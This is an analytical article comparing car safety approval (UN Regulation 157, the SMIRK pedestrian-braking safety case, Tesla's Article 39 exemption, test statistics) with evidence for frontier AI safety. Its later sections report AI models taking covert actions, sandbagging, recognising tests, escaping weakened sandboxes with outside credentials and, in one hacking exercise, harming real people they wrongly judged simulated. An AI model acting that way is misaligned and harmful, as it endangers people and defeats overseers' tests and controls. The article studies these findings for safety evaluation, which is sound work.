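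The UN group is writing a reference document that would bring such material together for authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Initial consolidated draft reference document* (2026) summarises the May 2026 version, which covers perception, planning and control as well as systems in which one network does everything. The draft lists risks including black-box behaviour, insufficient test coverage and "distribution shift", where road conditions differ from those in the training data. For each risk, it gives examples of what a manufacturer can do. GlobalAutoRegs also lists proposed additions. One would apply the nine data properties throughout verification. Another would require a manufacturer to re-examine the safety argument if it detects drift between its data and road conditions.

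The document is unfinished and will not bind anyone. Its drafters have instructions to avoid prescriptive guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In July the group received a proposal to restructure most of it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal to refresh the working draft reference document*, 2026), and the schedule runs until June 2027. An assessor of a Level 3 car can already ask for evidence in the form of ISO/PAS 8800 or AMLAS, but Regulation No. 157 doesn't require the manufacturer to supply it in that form.

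### A complete safety case for one small network

Borg and colleagues applied SOTIF and AMLAS to a system called SMIRK in a two-year project with Swedish companies. They published the whole safety case, the code and 185 GB of images. In a simulated car, SMIRK brakes for pedestrians and leaves everything else to the driver, so it is a Level 1 system.

A radar tracks objects and calculates the time to a collision. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network looks for pedestrians in the camera picture. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the picture resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks. The anomaly detector is also a neural network, which compresses the picture into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Because it was trained on pedestrians,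 it should rebuild them well and unfamiliar objects badly, so it rejects the picture when the copy differs greatly from the original.

The researchers restricted the ODD to a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

SMIRK's developers began by requiring the system to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. "If" covers the hazard of a missed pedestrian, and "only if" covers "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something else and the driver has no chance to prevent it. From this requirement they derived numerical targets for the network, such as 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres. They took the 93% from an example in the York guidance and checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK. They did not calculate it from an acceptable number of accidents, so the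 choice of 93% as "safe enough" rests largely on convention.

The data specification contains twenty requirements under the headings relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For instance, the images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, at every angle, and at speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The simulator offered eight human figures, and the researchers put each through 616 scenarios. They trained the network on a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a businessman. The developers used two other figures for their own tests. Engineers who had not helped develop the network ran the final verification on the three figures held back for it, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

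| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produces too many false detections. The anomaly detector solves this problem but also rejects some real pedestrians, which raises the share of sequences with repeated misses to 2.3%. The written requirement allows repeated misses in at most 1% of sequences, but Borg and colleagues compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3% and count the requirement as met. Measured against the requirements as written, neither version of the component passes all four tests. An assessor can find this in a few minutes by comparing the specification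 with the results, but only because the researchers published both.

The breakdown by type of pedestrian shows a more serious problem. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses in the verification images, all of them within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 involved the construction worker, for whom misses rose from 54 to 2,600. The detector is designed to reject unfamiliar objects, and it probably rejected him because his work clothes look unlike anything the three training figures wore. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection can cancel the braking.

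The tests of the complete system went better. The researchers selected 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of figure, distance, speed and angle, so that every pair of values appeared at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, including those with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. SMIRK never braked for the geometric shapes that stood in for other objects.

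Those shapes are also the main weakness of the evidence on ghost braking. Only scripted objects appear in the simulator, so the case contains no dogs, road signs or plastic bags, and Borg and colleagues accept that this severely limits their negative examples. All pedestrians had the same radar signature. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the researchers switched it off below 10 metres. With the detector in use, the component missed more than a fifth of the pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. The tests followed a systematic grid rather than searching for the unknown scenarios that are the main focus of SOTIF, and the researchers left search algorithms for later work.

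Despite the paper's title, the evidence supports a claim only about eight figures on an empty simulated road. The researchers forbid anyone to use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also report that the project removed most traces of who had contributed what because the companies were worried about liability. The safety case is valuable mainly because a reader can trace a requirement to the data and results and find where the argument fails.

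### Approval by exemption for an end-to-end system

The SMIRK network has one task, and its output is a box that anyone can compare with the picture. An "end-to-end" system uses one large network to turn sensor data into driving commands, so there may be no box to check. In *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation for the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain that such systems cannot fully meet the current rules for driver assistance. It is sometimes impractical to hold the network to the specific limits in the rules. The traditional tests also depend on repeating a situation, which works only to a limited extent with such a system.

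The presentation names no manufacturer, but RDW had already provisionally approved one system of this kind, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish authority Traficom (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. Despite its old name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it throughout, but may take their hands off the wheel.

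RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility, describe measures that ensure at least equivalent safety, and prove this with test results. At first, the approval is valid only in the country that grants it. Other member states can accept it, and they may vote on approval for the whole EU on 15 December.

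Tesla asked for five exemptions in *Article 39*, its published evidence. They let the system start manoeuvres without first asking for hands on the wheel, on motorways and on other roads, even if the driver monitoring has just given a warning. They also let it corner harder than the rules permit and exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. In November, RDW approved a change that cut this speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Tesla can evidently set fixed limits on at least some of an end-to-end system's behaviour.

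Tesla's evidence consists mostly of outcomes. In North America, customers drove nearly two billion miles with the system in 2025. Their rate of major collisions was 40 to 69% lower than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. In Europe, Tesla's engineering fleet covered about 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that the company attributed to the system. It also passed more than 99% of about 230,000 checks at junctions, crossings and similar places in six cities. Tesla cautions that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, time of day or traffic density. Drivers decide when to switch the system on, and if they do so mainly in easy conditions, the comparisons will overstate its safety.

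RDW had its own data experts review Tesla's statistics and also tested the system itself. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June 2026, describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also compared European test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. It requires monthly reports instead of the usual annual ones. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW calls "relevant incidents".

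This is substantial evidence about a car with a driver who is watching the road. It is much weaker evidence about the network, because the collisions don't include mistakes that the driver corrects in time. RDW attributes the system's safety to strict monitoring of the driver, and Tesla argues that judging the system only by how it performs manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization". A Level 3 manufacturer could not rely on the same comparison, because its driver may be watching a film when the network makes a mistake.

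RDW's conclusion has also become more cautious. When it issued the approval, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it wrote "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires. Outsiders have difficulty judging either statement because the assessment has been confidential at Tesla's request since 2024, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). ETSC, a European road safety organisation, has asked RDW how it verified that the system is equally safe in countries with different roads and traffic.

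### What frontier developers cannot specify

The safety case for SMIRK works because each step limits the next. The researchers could specify what the data must contain because the ODD defines what can happen on the road, and they could count errors because the requirement defines what an error is. Frontier developers have trouble with all these steps.

The researchers in Sweden could cover every pair of conditions with 25 tests because they had listed the conditions. A general-purpose model has no bounded operational design domain, so its developer cannot make such a list or say what share of possible situations the tests cover.

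A frontier AI developer also does not choose its data to meet a safety requirement. It may filter out some pretraining text, but nobody can write a data requirement for honesty equivalent to "all distances from 10 to 100 metres". Several of the nine data properties have no meaning without a stated use, because a dataset can't be judged representative until someone says what it should represent. Independence is also hard to ensure, because test questions and discussions of them spread across the internet and can end up in the next model's training data.

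Defining the measure is the hardest part. In SMIRK, the simulator provides the pedestrian's position. The measure was still imperfect, because the researchers counted a detection as false if the box overlapped too little with the pedestrian, even though braking would have been right. But they could look at the image and see what had happened. If a developer wants to show that its model does not deceive users, evaluators have to decide whether a false statement was a deception or an ordinary mistake, and whether leaving out a fact counts. Two evaluators can reasonably disagree, and two companies can publish rates that measure different things.

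End-to-end cars have part of the same gap. Tesla describes collision avoidance and safe distances as "natural emergent properties" of a network that learned to imitate good human driving. In the second stage of AMLAS, the manufacturer then has no intermediate output for which to set a requirement like the one for the box. It has to set requirements for the driving as a whole and argue from outcomes, much as an AI developer argues from evaluations. Still, such a car controls only its own movement, traffic law describes much of what it should do, and everyone can agree on whether it has been in a collision.

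### Training that reduces a measured behaviour

A developer that cannot specify a model's behaviour in advance can at least try to change it and measure the result. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried this with scheming in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Because scheming is difficult to observe, they measured "covert actions" instead, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained models to reason about written principles against such actions before acting, then tested them in more than 180 environments that differed strongly from the training tasks. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

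This is about a thirtyfold reduction, and the test was harder than SMIRK's in one respect, because the o3 model faced tasks of a different kind, while SMIRK's network faced new figures in a familiar simulator. The researchers also tried the method on a model they had previously trained to pursue a hidden goal. The method largely stopped this behaviour, though further attempts to provoke misbehaviour still succeeded.

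The 0.4% figure leaves two gaps in a safety case. First, it was measured in environments designed to tempt the model, and nobody knows how often such temptations arise in ordinary use. In ISO 26262 terms, the exposure rating is missing. If a million tasks contained a comparable temptation, the rate would imply 4,000 covert actions, but the real number of such tasks could be far lower or higher. Second, nobody had stated beforehand what rate would be acceptable, so the result shows that the model improved but not that it is good enough.

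A more fundamental difficulty, which has no equivalent in SMIRK, is that the models may recognise when they are being tested. Their written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this possibility, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. A pedestrian detector processes a picture in the same way whether it comes from a test or from the road. Volkswagen's diesel cars did behave differently in emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to do so. A language model can acquire this ability from its training without anyone intending it, and good test results are then weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

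### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research might avoid this problem, because it examines how a network arrives at its output as well as the output. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up a network. Many researchers had concluded that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, so that nobody could say what an active neuron meant. "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

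If this finding holds widely, engineers could examine a network more as they examine a machine, starting from parts with identifiable functions. The finding doesn't establish that yet, because a neuron that contributes only one concept at a time could still contribute different concepts in different texts. Knowing the concepts also isn't enough to predict what the model will do with them, because a model that helps a novelist describe a fraud and a model that commits one may well use many of the same neurons.

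Interpretability would become evidence for a safety case if researchers could use it to make predictions and then check them. They might infer from a model's neurons which inputs will cause a dangerous error, and then test those inputs. This would be a new way to search for triggering conditions, and it could reveal an unknown hazardous scenario before anyone encountered it. Alternatively, one team could hide flaws in models and another could look for them, which would measure how often the method finds flaws.

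Car manufacturers could use such a method too. The networks in SMIRK produce outputs without explanations, and Borg and colleagues relied on simple measures that an assessor can understand. They could count how often the anomaly detector rejected the construction worker, but they could not show whether his helmet, his jacket or something else in the picture caused the rejections.

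## Evidence from tests and statistics

An assessor can count how often a network makes mistakes even if nobody can explain why it makes them. In car approval, the authority watches the car handle specified situations on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer compares its own, much larger set of results with human driving.

### On the test track

Annex 5 of the United Nations regulation lists the track tests. The technical service runs them itself or watches the manufacturer run them.

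| Test | Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | The vehicle in front swerves within the lane, or another drives close beside | Stay in its lane with a steady motion |
| Blocked lane | A stationary car, motorcycle, pedestrian or obstacle blocks all or part of the lane | Avoid a collision at any speed up to its maximum |
| Crossing pedestrian | A dummy crosses at 5 km/h while the car drives at up to 60 km/h | Avoid a collision |
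| Braking vehicle in front | The vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops | Avoid a collision |
| Cut-in | A vehicle moves into the lane a short distance ahead | Avoid a collision if a careful driver could |
| Cut-out | The vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle | Avoid a collision |
| Harmless object | A manhole cover or small branch lies in the lane | Not brake harder than 5 m/s² |

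The last test is needed because a car that brakes hard for everything would do well in most of the other tests but could be hit from behind.

The annex lets the authority choose most speeds and distances within the limits the manufacturer has declared. The authority records them so that others can repeat the test. Because the requirements apply to every combination of conditions in which the system is designed to work, the manufacturer can't prepare the car for one known course. The authority may also look into rarer situations, such as a wrong-way driver.

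### Was the crash preventable?

Suppose an ALKS car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) on a dry motorway when a car in the next lane, doing 72 km/h (20 m/s), starts to drift into its lane. The gap between them shrinks by 10 metres every second. Could a competent and careful driver avoid a crash?

Annex 3 contains two models of such a driver. In one, the driver anticipates the danger and brakes gently at first, then harder, up to 6 m/s². In the other, which is easier to calculate by hand, the driver recognises the danger later and brakes at 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Timing starts when the centre of the other car is 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that far without changing lanes.

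| What the model driver does | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judges that the other car is cutting in | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Reacts, but is not yet braking | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Brakes with increasing force | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Brakes fully until both cars travel at the same speed | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | about 2.8 s | about 21 m |

If the gap was 25 metres when timing started, the model driver would avoid the other car with four metres to spare, so a crash by the ALKS car would count as preventable. If the gap was 18 metres, the model driver would hit the other car at a speed difference of about 24 km/h, so the crash would count as unpreventable. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds a metre to the gap the model driver needs to avoid a crash.

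Annex 3 is guidance. The binding rule, in the main text of the regulation, is a formula for the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. The car must avoid the crash if:

TTC > speed difference / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The measurement takes place when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The rule applies if that car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In the example, the limit is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide and drifts at 1 m/s out of a lane 3.5 metres wide, the 11.8-metre gap corresponds to about 20 metres when timing starts for the model driver, so the formula and the model nearly agree in this case.

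The model driver sets only a minimum standard, because a computer can react faster than a person. An ALKS that began to brake after 0.3 seconds instead of 1.15 would need a gap of only about 12.5 metres, and would avoid the crash that the model driver could not. The regulation requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

The authority must include "difficult" cases, in which braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a crash. In this example, those are cases with gaps between about 21 and 23 metres. The authority must also consider cases in which a crash is unavoidable, because the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy just before an impact. The manufacturer may demonstrate this with documents if the authority agrees.

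### Simulation and public roads

Nobody can test every gap, speed and sideways drift on a track, so manufacturers also use simulators. The regulation permits this, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or in traffic. The manufacturer must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario being tested and that its results agree with physical tests. Suppose the simulator predicts that the car will stay four metres behind a car that cuts in. If the distance on the track is 3.8 metres, the authority has some reason to trust the simulator for similar cut-ins. If the distance is one metre, even thousands of simulated successes are weak evidence that the car handles cut-ins safely.

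Simulation may not replace the physical tests in Annexes 5 and 6. Engineers who build a simulator can leave out the same things they overlooked when designing the car, and a physical test can reveal the omission.

Annex 6 covers the drives on public roads, which begin after the car has passed its track tests and the authority has assessed the risk. The authority chooses the route, the time of day and the conditions, and must include challenging situations such as tight curves and merging traffic. It must also include an attempt to activate the system in a town, driving behind a lorry, and at least ten approaches to stop-and-go traffic.

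The drives are long enough once every mandatory situation has occurred and the car has driven itself for at least five hours in heavy congestion and ten in free-flowing traffic. Sixteen hours of testing are also enough if all the mandatory situations have occurred. If a recommended situation, such as an approaching ambulance, does not occur, the manufacturer can submit its own test results. The assessors measure the distances the car keeps and look for unpredictable behaviour, such as braking for no reason.

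### Safe compared with what?

These tests check specific duties. The manufacturer's own validation has to show that the system meets the broader acceptance criterion of no more risk than manual driving, both overall and in each scenario. Suppose manually driven cars have eight serious rear-end crashes and two serious cut-in crashes per billion kilometres. A system with two rear-end crashes and five cut-in crashes would reduce the total from ten to seven but still fail, because it handles cut-ins worse than people do.

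A frontier AI developer has no such obvious comparison, but it could use a fixed limit. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 10⁻⁷ per year or more. This limit doesn't depend on what competitors do, but no test could directly show that a model meets it, because it allows fewer than one such event in ten million years on average.

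The developer could also compare the model with a person doing the same job, such as a competent and careful programmer. This comparison is closest to the car criterion, but employers don't publish statistics on how often careful programmers exceed their authority. Also, unlike a programmer, a model can run as thousands of copies that all make the same mistake.

For misuse, it is probably most useful to measure how much risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Researchers could give two groups of novices a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. One group would use the new model, and the other only a search engine and older tools. If 12% of the first group succeed and 10% of the second, the model adds two percentage points to the success rate.

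This measures what the release would change, but a difference that small is hard to detect. The researchers would need nearly 4,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

The baseline can also rise over time, as in Moonshot's comparison with a rival's hacking model. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk from the tools already available, the risk after ten releases could reach 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. Developers could prevent this by fixing the baseline, for instance at the tools available in a particular year.

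### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system completes *n* trials without a failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* successes in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This probability falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. For example, 300 clean trials support the claim that the system fails less than once in 100 trials. This inference holds only if the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use.

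Suppose that manually driven cars have one fatal crash per 500 million kilometres on the motorways where an ALKS will operate. To show at this level of confidence that the ALKS does no worse, the manufacturer needs three times that distance, or 1.5 billion kilometres, without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 100 km/h would take 17 years to cover it. If one fatal crash occurred, the required distance would rise to about 2.4 billion kilometres. Strictly speaking, the manufacturer would have to restart the count whenever it changed the software in a way that affected driving.

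The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as the human baseline would have only a 5% chance of driving 1.5 billion kilometres without a fatal crash. A car would have to be more than four times as safe as the baseline to have a 50% chance.

By comparison, the official road drives cover perhaps 1,300 kilometres. On their own, they could only show that the car has a fatal crash less often than about once every 430 kilometres, which falls short of the target by a factor of about a million. The drives are useful for finding gross faults and problems in ordinary traffic, but evidence on rare crashes has to come from elsewhere.

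The same bound applies to AI. To support a claim that its model commits a harmful act less than once in a million requests, a developer needs about three million trials with no harmful act.

Three million trials are much easier to run on a model than on a car, because the developer can run many copies at once. Checking the results takes more work. A person spending one minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. The developer can use another AI model as the judge, but if it misses half of the harmful acts, the developer needs six million trials with no alarm to support the same claim.

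Bloomfield and Rushby point out that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and that everyday assurance methods do not scale to that level. A developer with 1,000 clean trials can claim a failure rate below three in 1,000. To claim a rate a thousand times lower, it needs a thousand times as many trials, and the assumptions behind the calculation have to hold much more exactly.

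### How car approval copes

Car manufacturers avoid billions of kilometres of test driving by dividing driving into scenarios. Suppose road recordings show that a dangerous cut-in happens once every 10,000 kilometres, and the manufacturer sets a limit of one fatal cut-in crash per five billion kilometres. The limit then allows one fatal crash per 500,000 dangerous cut-ins. To support the claim that the car meets this limit, the manufacturer would need about 1.5 million simulated cut-ins without a fatal crash, instead of 15 billion kilometres on the road.

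This works only if the recordings show how often cut-ins occur and how they vary, and if the simulator reproduces them correctly. The track tests help check the simulator. Hazard and fault analysis covers rare component failures that might never occur during a test. Monitoring after the sale can reveal situations that nobody listed, the "unknown, unsafe" scenarios of SOTIF.

A few track tests can provide evidence about many untested cases, because engineers can test near the car's physical limit and infer that easier cases are safe. If the car avoids a collision when another vehicle cuts in 22 metres ahead, it should also avoid one at 25 metres under otherwise identical conditions.

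The inference is weaker for a learned component. Nobody could have predicted SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker from the laws of motion. The inference is even weaker for language models, because nobody can order requests by difficulty. For example, a model that refuses a thousand crude requests for help with a crime may comply with a polite one.

### Representative and independent trials

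The 3/*n* bound holds only if the test requests resemble those that users will make. Developers have an advantage over car manufacturers here because they can sample past requests at random, as far as their privacy rules allow. But people give a more capable model new kinds of work, so past requests may not represent future ones. The bound also doesn't cover attackers, who search for weaknesses instead of choosing requests at random.

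The trials must also be independent. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 requests and has a program produce 3,000 variations of each, for a total of three million trials. If the model responds to all variations of a request in the same way, the developer has effectively run only 1,000 trials, and the bound is three in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

A small number of trials can still be informative when something goes wrong. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

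Nine out of 43 is 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. If the institute had stopped after ten runs, it would have had roughly a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even if all 43 runs had been clean, they would only have supported the claim that the rate was below 7%.

The 21% comes from a hacking exercise without safeguards, so it doesn't predict how often the model would do this for ordinary customers. It does disprove any claim that the model would never do it, since one counterexample is enough, though no number of clean trials could prove such a claim.

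### Finding out what a model can do

A car must do well to pass a track test, but a developer testing a model for dangerous capabilities hopes it will do badly. Anything that lowers the model's score makes the result more reassuring. The template by Goemans and colleagues therefore requires evaluators to bring out the model's full ability, a process researchers call "elicitation".

The release of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much judgement this involves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined it before release, using ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic. It concluded the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

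METR based the first conclusion mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher and the model's strong performance on one task. Strong performance is good evidence of ability, because the model could not have achieved it otherwise. The second conclusion is about what the model cannot do, and evaluators may always have missed a better way of using it. METR refers readers to its later assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information.

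The one-year margin for improvements that Buhl and colleagues propose can make up for some of what the tests miss. Engineers similarly design bridges to carry more than the heaviest expected lorry, but they know the weight of lorries much better than anyone knows how much AI will improve over the next year.

### A system that may recognise the test

The bound also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The UN regulation addresses test awareness only in other drivers. On public roads, the manufacturer must minimize visible changes to the test car, such as extra cameras, so that people nearby are less likely to notice the test and drive differently. The manufacturer may not modify the driving system itself for these tests.

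A language model can notice such clues itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

The 96% figure means that the evaluators saw very few cases in which the model showed no sign of considering that it might be in a test, and those are the cases most like ordinary use. It does not establish that the model behaved differently because it considered this possibility, just as a person who suspects that a customer is a mystery shopper may still serve that customer as usual.

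Suppose a model treats 96% of test trials as likely tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. Evaluators would measure a failure rate of 0.4%. If the model never treats customers' requests as likely tests, its failure rate in use would be 10%, or 25 times higher. More trials of the same kind would only make the misleading 0.4% figure more precise.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether the suspicion affects what the model does. An investigator reviews each test transcript with tools that read the model's internal states, and another model gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post on the forum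 LessWrong, gives these figures. The 43% and the 96% measure different things, since a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought.

The post's main objection is that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. This matters for a safety case because the test results would still be useful if awareness made the model slightly more polite, but badly misleading if it stopped the model from stealing passwords.

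Awareness may also make a model behave worse. The people attacked in the July incident were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

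Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model treated the situation as unreal. This is sensible because a model that wrongly treats real people as simulated can do real harm. Their experiment resembles the check on a car simulator, since the simulated exercise reproduced a kind of reasoning that had occurred in the real incident.

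The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Evaluators could investigate this as OpenAI and Apollo Research did, by making the model more or less aware of a possible test. If the failure rate stayed the same, the results would be more credible predictions of behavior in ordinary use. If it changed, the evaluators would at least know the direction of the effect and could estimate its size.

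### Reading the sandbox figures

A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and observed whether its models used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

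This nearly 13-fold reduction is good evidence that the newer model breaks out less often under these test conditions, but the behaviour still occurs. How much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work depends partly on how much awareness of the test contributed to it.

The breakout rate in ordinary use also depends on how often the model encounters a comparable weakness there, so the 3.1% alone does not give that rate. The rate of covert actions in the o3 tests has the same limitation. The calculation is the same as for dangerous cut-ins. If the acceptable limit is one breakout per million tasks and the model breaks out in 3.1% of tasks with a weak sandbox, at most one task in 31,000 may have such a sandbox. For Mythos 5, the maximum would be one task in 390,000.

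The developer could check its own systems against such a limit, though it usually can't inspect its customers' systems. The calculation also assumes that the model uses only weaknesses it happens to come across. A model that searches for them will find weak sandboxes more often than a random inspection would.

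## Evidence that a failure ends safely

Testing cannot reduce a failure rate to zero, so the manufacturer of a Level 3 car also has to show what happens after something fails. The person in the driver's seat may be watching a film when it does, and the car has to keep driving with whatever still works until they respond.

### What is left to drive the car

Partial operation, one of the three fallbacks in the United Nations regulation, suits a failure that leaves most of the car working. If the rear radar fails, for example, the car can still keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead, but it must stop changing lanes because it can no longer check whether the next lane is free.

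The manufacturer needs a separate back-up where a single failure would otherwise leave nothing in control. This might be a second computer with its own power supply that can only hold the lane and brake. The system can safely switch off only once the driver has taken over or the car has stopped. If it switched off earlier, at 130 km/h, the car would travel 36 metres in the first second with nobody steering. A manufacturer may therefore have the back-up take over and drive with reduced abilities until it can safely switch off.

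All of this depends on the car detecting the failure, so the system must check itself continuously. After the car starts, for example, it must detect at least one object at the full distance the manufacturer has declared. A radar whose range is halved by a dirty cover would fail this check, even if its signals looked normal. Engineers can test fault detection by causing faults, such as a cut cable, a tilted sensor or a frozen image, and measuring how long the car takes to request a takeover. During a two-second delay at 130 km/h, the car travels 72 metres with an undetected fault.

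### From trigger to standstill

The regulation separates planned events, such as the motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks or an approaching ambulance. A third kind of trigger is a severe failure, after which the car may begin to stop at once. A severe failure is either a very improbable failure of an essential part, such as a control unit, or a failure that would also affect manual driving, such as a loss of braking.

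The failure of a single sensor doesn't count as severe unless something else makes it dangerous. After a non-severe failure, the car must request a takeover immediately but still give the driver ten seconds to respond. At 130 km/h, those ten seconds and a stop at 4 m/s² take 19 seconds in total, and the car has to drive without that sensor throughout. The manufacturer declares which failures count as severe. The car doesn't have to wait ten seconds after a severe failure, so an assessor should look for failures declared severe only because the back-up is weak.

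| Time after the request | What the car does | Evidence that the step works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Warns the driver and keeps driving | Deliberate faults and staged events, with the delay before the warning |
| By 4 s | Adds a vibration or similar physical signal and makes the warning more insistent | Trials with distracted drivers |
| From 10 s | Begins the minimum risk manoeuvre and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s² | Track tests and records of where the car stops |
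| At standstill | Switches the system off and keeps the hazard lights on | Checks that nobody can reactivate the system without restarting the car |

The car may brake harder than 4 m/s² after a severe failure, or very briefly as a jolt to alert the driver. During the first ten seconds, it may slow down but should not stop unless the situation requires it.

A sudden obstacle often leaves too little time for the driver to take over. A car travelling at 130 km/h reaches a load lying 200 metres ahead in only five and a half seconds, so it has to brake by itself while it requests the takeover. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 130 metres to stop. The driver then deals with what comes next, such as getting round the load.

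When the driver takes the wheel, the system checks that the driver is attentive, for instance by confirming that their eyes are on the road or the mirrors. After the system switches off, the car must not change automatically to a simpler function that continues to steer, because a driver could easily mistake it for the Level 3 system and look away again.

### How quickly distracted drivers respond

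Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, measured from the takeover request or the critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the overall average was 2.72 seconds.

To find out what slows drivers down, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study, then checked the results against correlations across all the studies and a statistical model that combined both approaches. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. In the few studies that made the comparison, drivers were about 1.4 seconds faster with a sound or vibration than with a visual signal alone, which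 supports the regulation's requirement to combine them. Closed eyes added about 1.2 seconds, also according to only a few studies.

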